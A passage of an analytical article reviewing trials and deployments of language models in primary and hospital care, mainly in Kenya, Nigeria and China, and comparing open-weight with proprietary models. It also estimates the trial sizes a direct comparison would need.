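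In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seventeen of the 18 researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, so an independent trial made sense as the next step.

### The Kenyan randomised trial

In Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 103 clinical officers at the same clinics were the unit of randomisation: 52 had AI Consult and 51 did not. They saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. An odds ratio below 1 means that the outcome was less common with the tool:

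| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 46% | 42% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
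| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

Treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool before adjustment, but less common after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers. The two groups were spread unevenly. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. The tool group probably had more patients at clinics where failure was common. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is quite possible. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, which made a modest benefit hard to detect.

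The better notes are weaker evidence of better care than they seem, because a tool that points out gaps in the record will lead officers to write fuller records even if they treat patients the same way. The trial found no difference in several of the officers' actions, including prescribing antibiotics or malaria drugs, starting treatment for high blood pressure and referring malnourished children. But spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost.

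Officers often did not act on good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. A more accurate model would probably not have changed the officers' responses much, so in such a clinic the score gap between open-weight and proprietary models may matter less than whether staff act on the advice.

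Fourteen days may also be too short to see some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer at Penda credits the tool with helping her find a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. Missing such a defect might not have counted as a treatment failure within two weeks. But one case cannot show how often this happens, and the trial was too small to measure rare events. Detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

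Penda's patients may also have had less to gain than patients elsewhere. The company audits its clinics regularly, and in 2019 and 2020 it introduced simple reminders based on decision trees. Together with other quality work, these raised the share of care that followed guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, without a language model. A rural public clinic might benefit more from AI Consult, but only if it has electronic records for the tool to read.

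Brey, Gitau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* that the effect of AI in poorer countries will depend less on new models than on data, governance, staff and evaluation. Two of the four authors work for the Gates Foundation, which funds such tools. The red alerts that officers ignored support the paper's argument. But Penda had good records, active management and trained staff, and the benefit to patients was still too small to detect.

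### Swahili models built on open weights

Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit, runs PROMPTS, a free text-message service that sends advice and appointment reminders to pregnant women and new mothers and answers their questions. IDRC, a Canadian funder, says that Jacaranda added simple AI in 2019 to sort messages by urgency and send prewritten replies, and replaced it in 2024 with its own Swahili language model. The current version, UlizaMama, is based on Meta's open-weight Llama 3 and handles more than 12,000 questions a day in Kenya, according to *Demo*, a short conference paper on building maternal health models. If the system detects a risk, a nurse takes over, according to The Agency Fund's *Jacaranda Health*.

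Jacaranda could retrain the model for Swahili and for its own patients without asking Meta to do it, the kind of local adaptation that advocates of open models hope for. Other organisations can download its general Swahili model, but the licence listed in Jacaranda Health's *Model Card for UlizaLlama3* rules out commercial use, which could be a problem for a private clinic that charges fees.

A randomised trial has tested a version of PROMPTS that did not use a language model. Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, recruited 6,139 pregnant women at 40 health facilities in late 2021 and offered the service at half of the facilities. The software classified each message and sent automated guidance in about 86% of cases, and staff answered the rest. Women at facilities with PROMPTS scored between 0.06 and 0.09 standard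 deviations higher on knowledge, preparation for birth, routine visits, newborn care and the content of care after birth. An effect of 0.08 would move an average woman from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

PROMPTS had no significant effect on whether women sought care for danger signs, probably the outcome most closely tied to survival. The women reported all outcomes themselves, and the trial was too small to measure effects on health. Some women at the comparison facilities may also have joined PROMPTS on their own, which would make the effects look smaller.

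It is unclear whether UlizaMama does better or worse than the system it replaced. Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health*, a funder's page, reports that Jacaranda's annual internal study found larger changes in behaviour than the trial did. An internal study is weaker evidence than a new trial would be.

HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation, has built two models for maternal health and vaccination on Llama 3.1 8B. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026), Nigerian doctors compared these models' answers with the original model's, without knowing which model wrote which. Six of the researchers work for HelpMum. This comparison can show whether training improved the answers, but not whether mothers act on them. HelpMum describes its trained models as proprietary, so starting from open weights does not always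 produce a model that other clinics can freely build on.

### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

The largest use of open-weight models in medicine is in China. The first hospital installed a DeepSeek model on 10 February 2025. By early March, at least 300 hospitals were using the company's models for diagnosis and decision support, according to Shen's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’*. The scoping review *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* searched the websites and social media accounts of China's top 100 hospitals and found 58 DeepSeek installations at 48 of them.

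*Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* reports that Peking Union Medical College Hospital runs the full R1 model, the largest version, on its own equipment. The PLA General Hospital in Beijing also runs R1 locally, because its data must stay inside the hospital. These are among the richest hospitals in the country, and the paper warns that their methods may not suit most others.

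Chinese doctors and researchers criticised how quickly hospitals adopted DeepSeek. A group with ties to Tsinghua University asked in the journal *JAMA* whether the adoption was "too fast, too soon". They warned of "substantial clinical risk" from over-reliance on unreliable models, and of extra work for clinicians when time is short. According to the Taipei Times (2025), they also said that social media pressured hospitals to install DeepSeek so as not to look "technologically backward", and that some patients bring DeepSeek's treatment plans to their doctors and insist on following them. The Wire China reports a wider concern among experts that adoption has outpaced regulation.

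Supporters point to time savings. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025) cites a 40-fold increase in the efficiency of patient follow-up. Even if that figure is right, it measures how fast staff can do the work, not whether patients are healthier.

None of the 27 studies of DeepSeek in medicine included in the scoping review tested a version that a hospital had installed. Hospitals choose their own version, hardware, documents and instructions, all of which can change the model's answers. A good result for R1 on published cases is therefore weak evidence of how well a particular hospital's system performs.

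### A trial of an open model for rare diseases

One randomised trial tested a model with downloadable weights, though on written cases instead of patients. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built RaDaR, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters based on an open-weight DeepSeek model, and trained it further on about 49,000 published cases and 105,000 synthetic ones. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take 16 GB, so it could run on a single desktop machine.

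The trial recruited 84 physicians from 28 Chinese hospitals, of whom 76 finished. Each worked through five cases in neurology, internal medicine or paediatrics, first unaided and then with help. One group could search the internet, and the other could search the internet and use RaDaR.

| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct diagnoses, unaided | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct diagnoses, with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
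| Minutes per case, with help | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Wrong diagnoses held with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |

The gain of 21 percentage points is large, with an interval from 11 to 32, and physicians using RaDaR took no extra time. But they were also more confident when they were wrong. Physicians with RaDaR were confidently wrong in about 33 of every 100 cases, compared with about 20 for those without it. A doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis may stop looking for the right one, which could cancel part of the benefit in practice.

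Chen and colleagues also ran RaDaR on the past records of 113 patients with confirmed rare diseases. In 61% of cases, the model's list of up to ten diseases included the right one before the patient's doctors first recorded suspecting it. The average lead was 1.9 months. One patient had had abnormal fatty growth on the left side of the body for 16 years, and RaDaR suggested the correct genetic disorder at the first visit, while the doctors considered it at the fourth. Because all 113 patients had a rare disease, the study can't show how many patients without one would have had needless tests because a rare disease appeared on the list.

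RaDaR did better than gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 on most of the tests. Chen and colleagues did not compare it with a leading proprietary model, and gave physicians in the control group only a search engine.

### What a direct comparison would take

None of these studies compared an open-weight model with a proprietary one in the care of patients:

| Study | Model | Compared with | Tested on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
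| Rutunda and colleagues | three proprietary, two open-weight | one another and local clinicians | written questions |
| Korom and colleagues | GPT-4o, proprietary | no model | patient visits |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o, proprietary | no model | patient visits, randomised |
| Vatsa and colleagues | message-sorting software | no service | pregnant women, randomised |
| Chen and colleagues | RaDaR, open-weight | internet search | written cases, randomised |

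The randomised evidence on patients comes from a proprietary language model, so using it to argue for open models means assuming that they would work equally well. For GPT-4o this is a reasonable assumption, since gpt-oss-120b scored much higher than GPT-4o on HealthBench. But GPT-4o did better than R1 on the Rwandan questions, so general test scores alone are not enough for a clinic to rely on.

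Penda's tool would make a direct comparison fairly easy to set up, because Korom and colleagues designed it so that any model can replace GPT-4o. The difficulty is the number of patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If GPT-4o lowers the rate of treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% and an open-weight model achieves half that reduction, a trial comparing them would need about 40,000 patients per group. The Kenyan trial enrolled fewer than 10,000 patients in twelve weeks, so at that pace enrolling 80,000 would take nearly two years. Treatment errors are much more common, so a trial measuring them could be smaller. If GPT-4o lowers them from 55% to 48% of visits and the open-weight model achieves half that reduction, about 3,000 reviewed visits per group would be enough.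 Both trials would need to be larger in practice, because patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results. A trial of errors is therefore feasible now, while a trial of treatment failures might finish after both models were out of date.

### Research that lags behind the models

Few medical studies of language models are randomised, controlled or prospective. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 papers listed between January 2023 and June 2026 in PubMed, the main index of medical research. Only 296 (2.5%) had such a design, and 84 of those were randomised controlled trials. The number of papers per quarter grew 45-fold, but the share with such a design has not risen over the last five quarters.

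For the 5,775 papers that named a datable model in the title or abstract, they measured

evaluation lag = quarter of publication − quarter in which the newest model named had its latest release

The average lag grew from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026. Some growth was inevitable, because a model ages once its developer stops updating it. If researchers had kept studying the same mix of models as in 2023, the lag would have reached 10.92 quarters. They did move to newer models, but this offset only about 56% of the ageing.

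Randomised trials tested older models than other studies did. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints. Of the 58 trials that named a model, 62% tested a family that its developer had discontinued, often GPT-3.5 or the original ChatGPT. Half of the 58 did not specify the version, so nobody can repeat them exactly.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials test outdated models mainly because researchers choose old ones, not because trials are slow. Their evidence is that trials of model families still under development lagged no more than other studies. I doubt this follows, because that group had only 22 trials and the measure itself hides how slow trials are.
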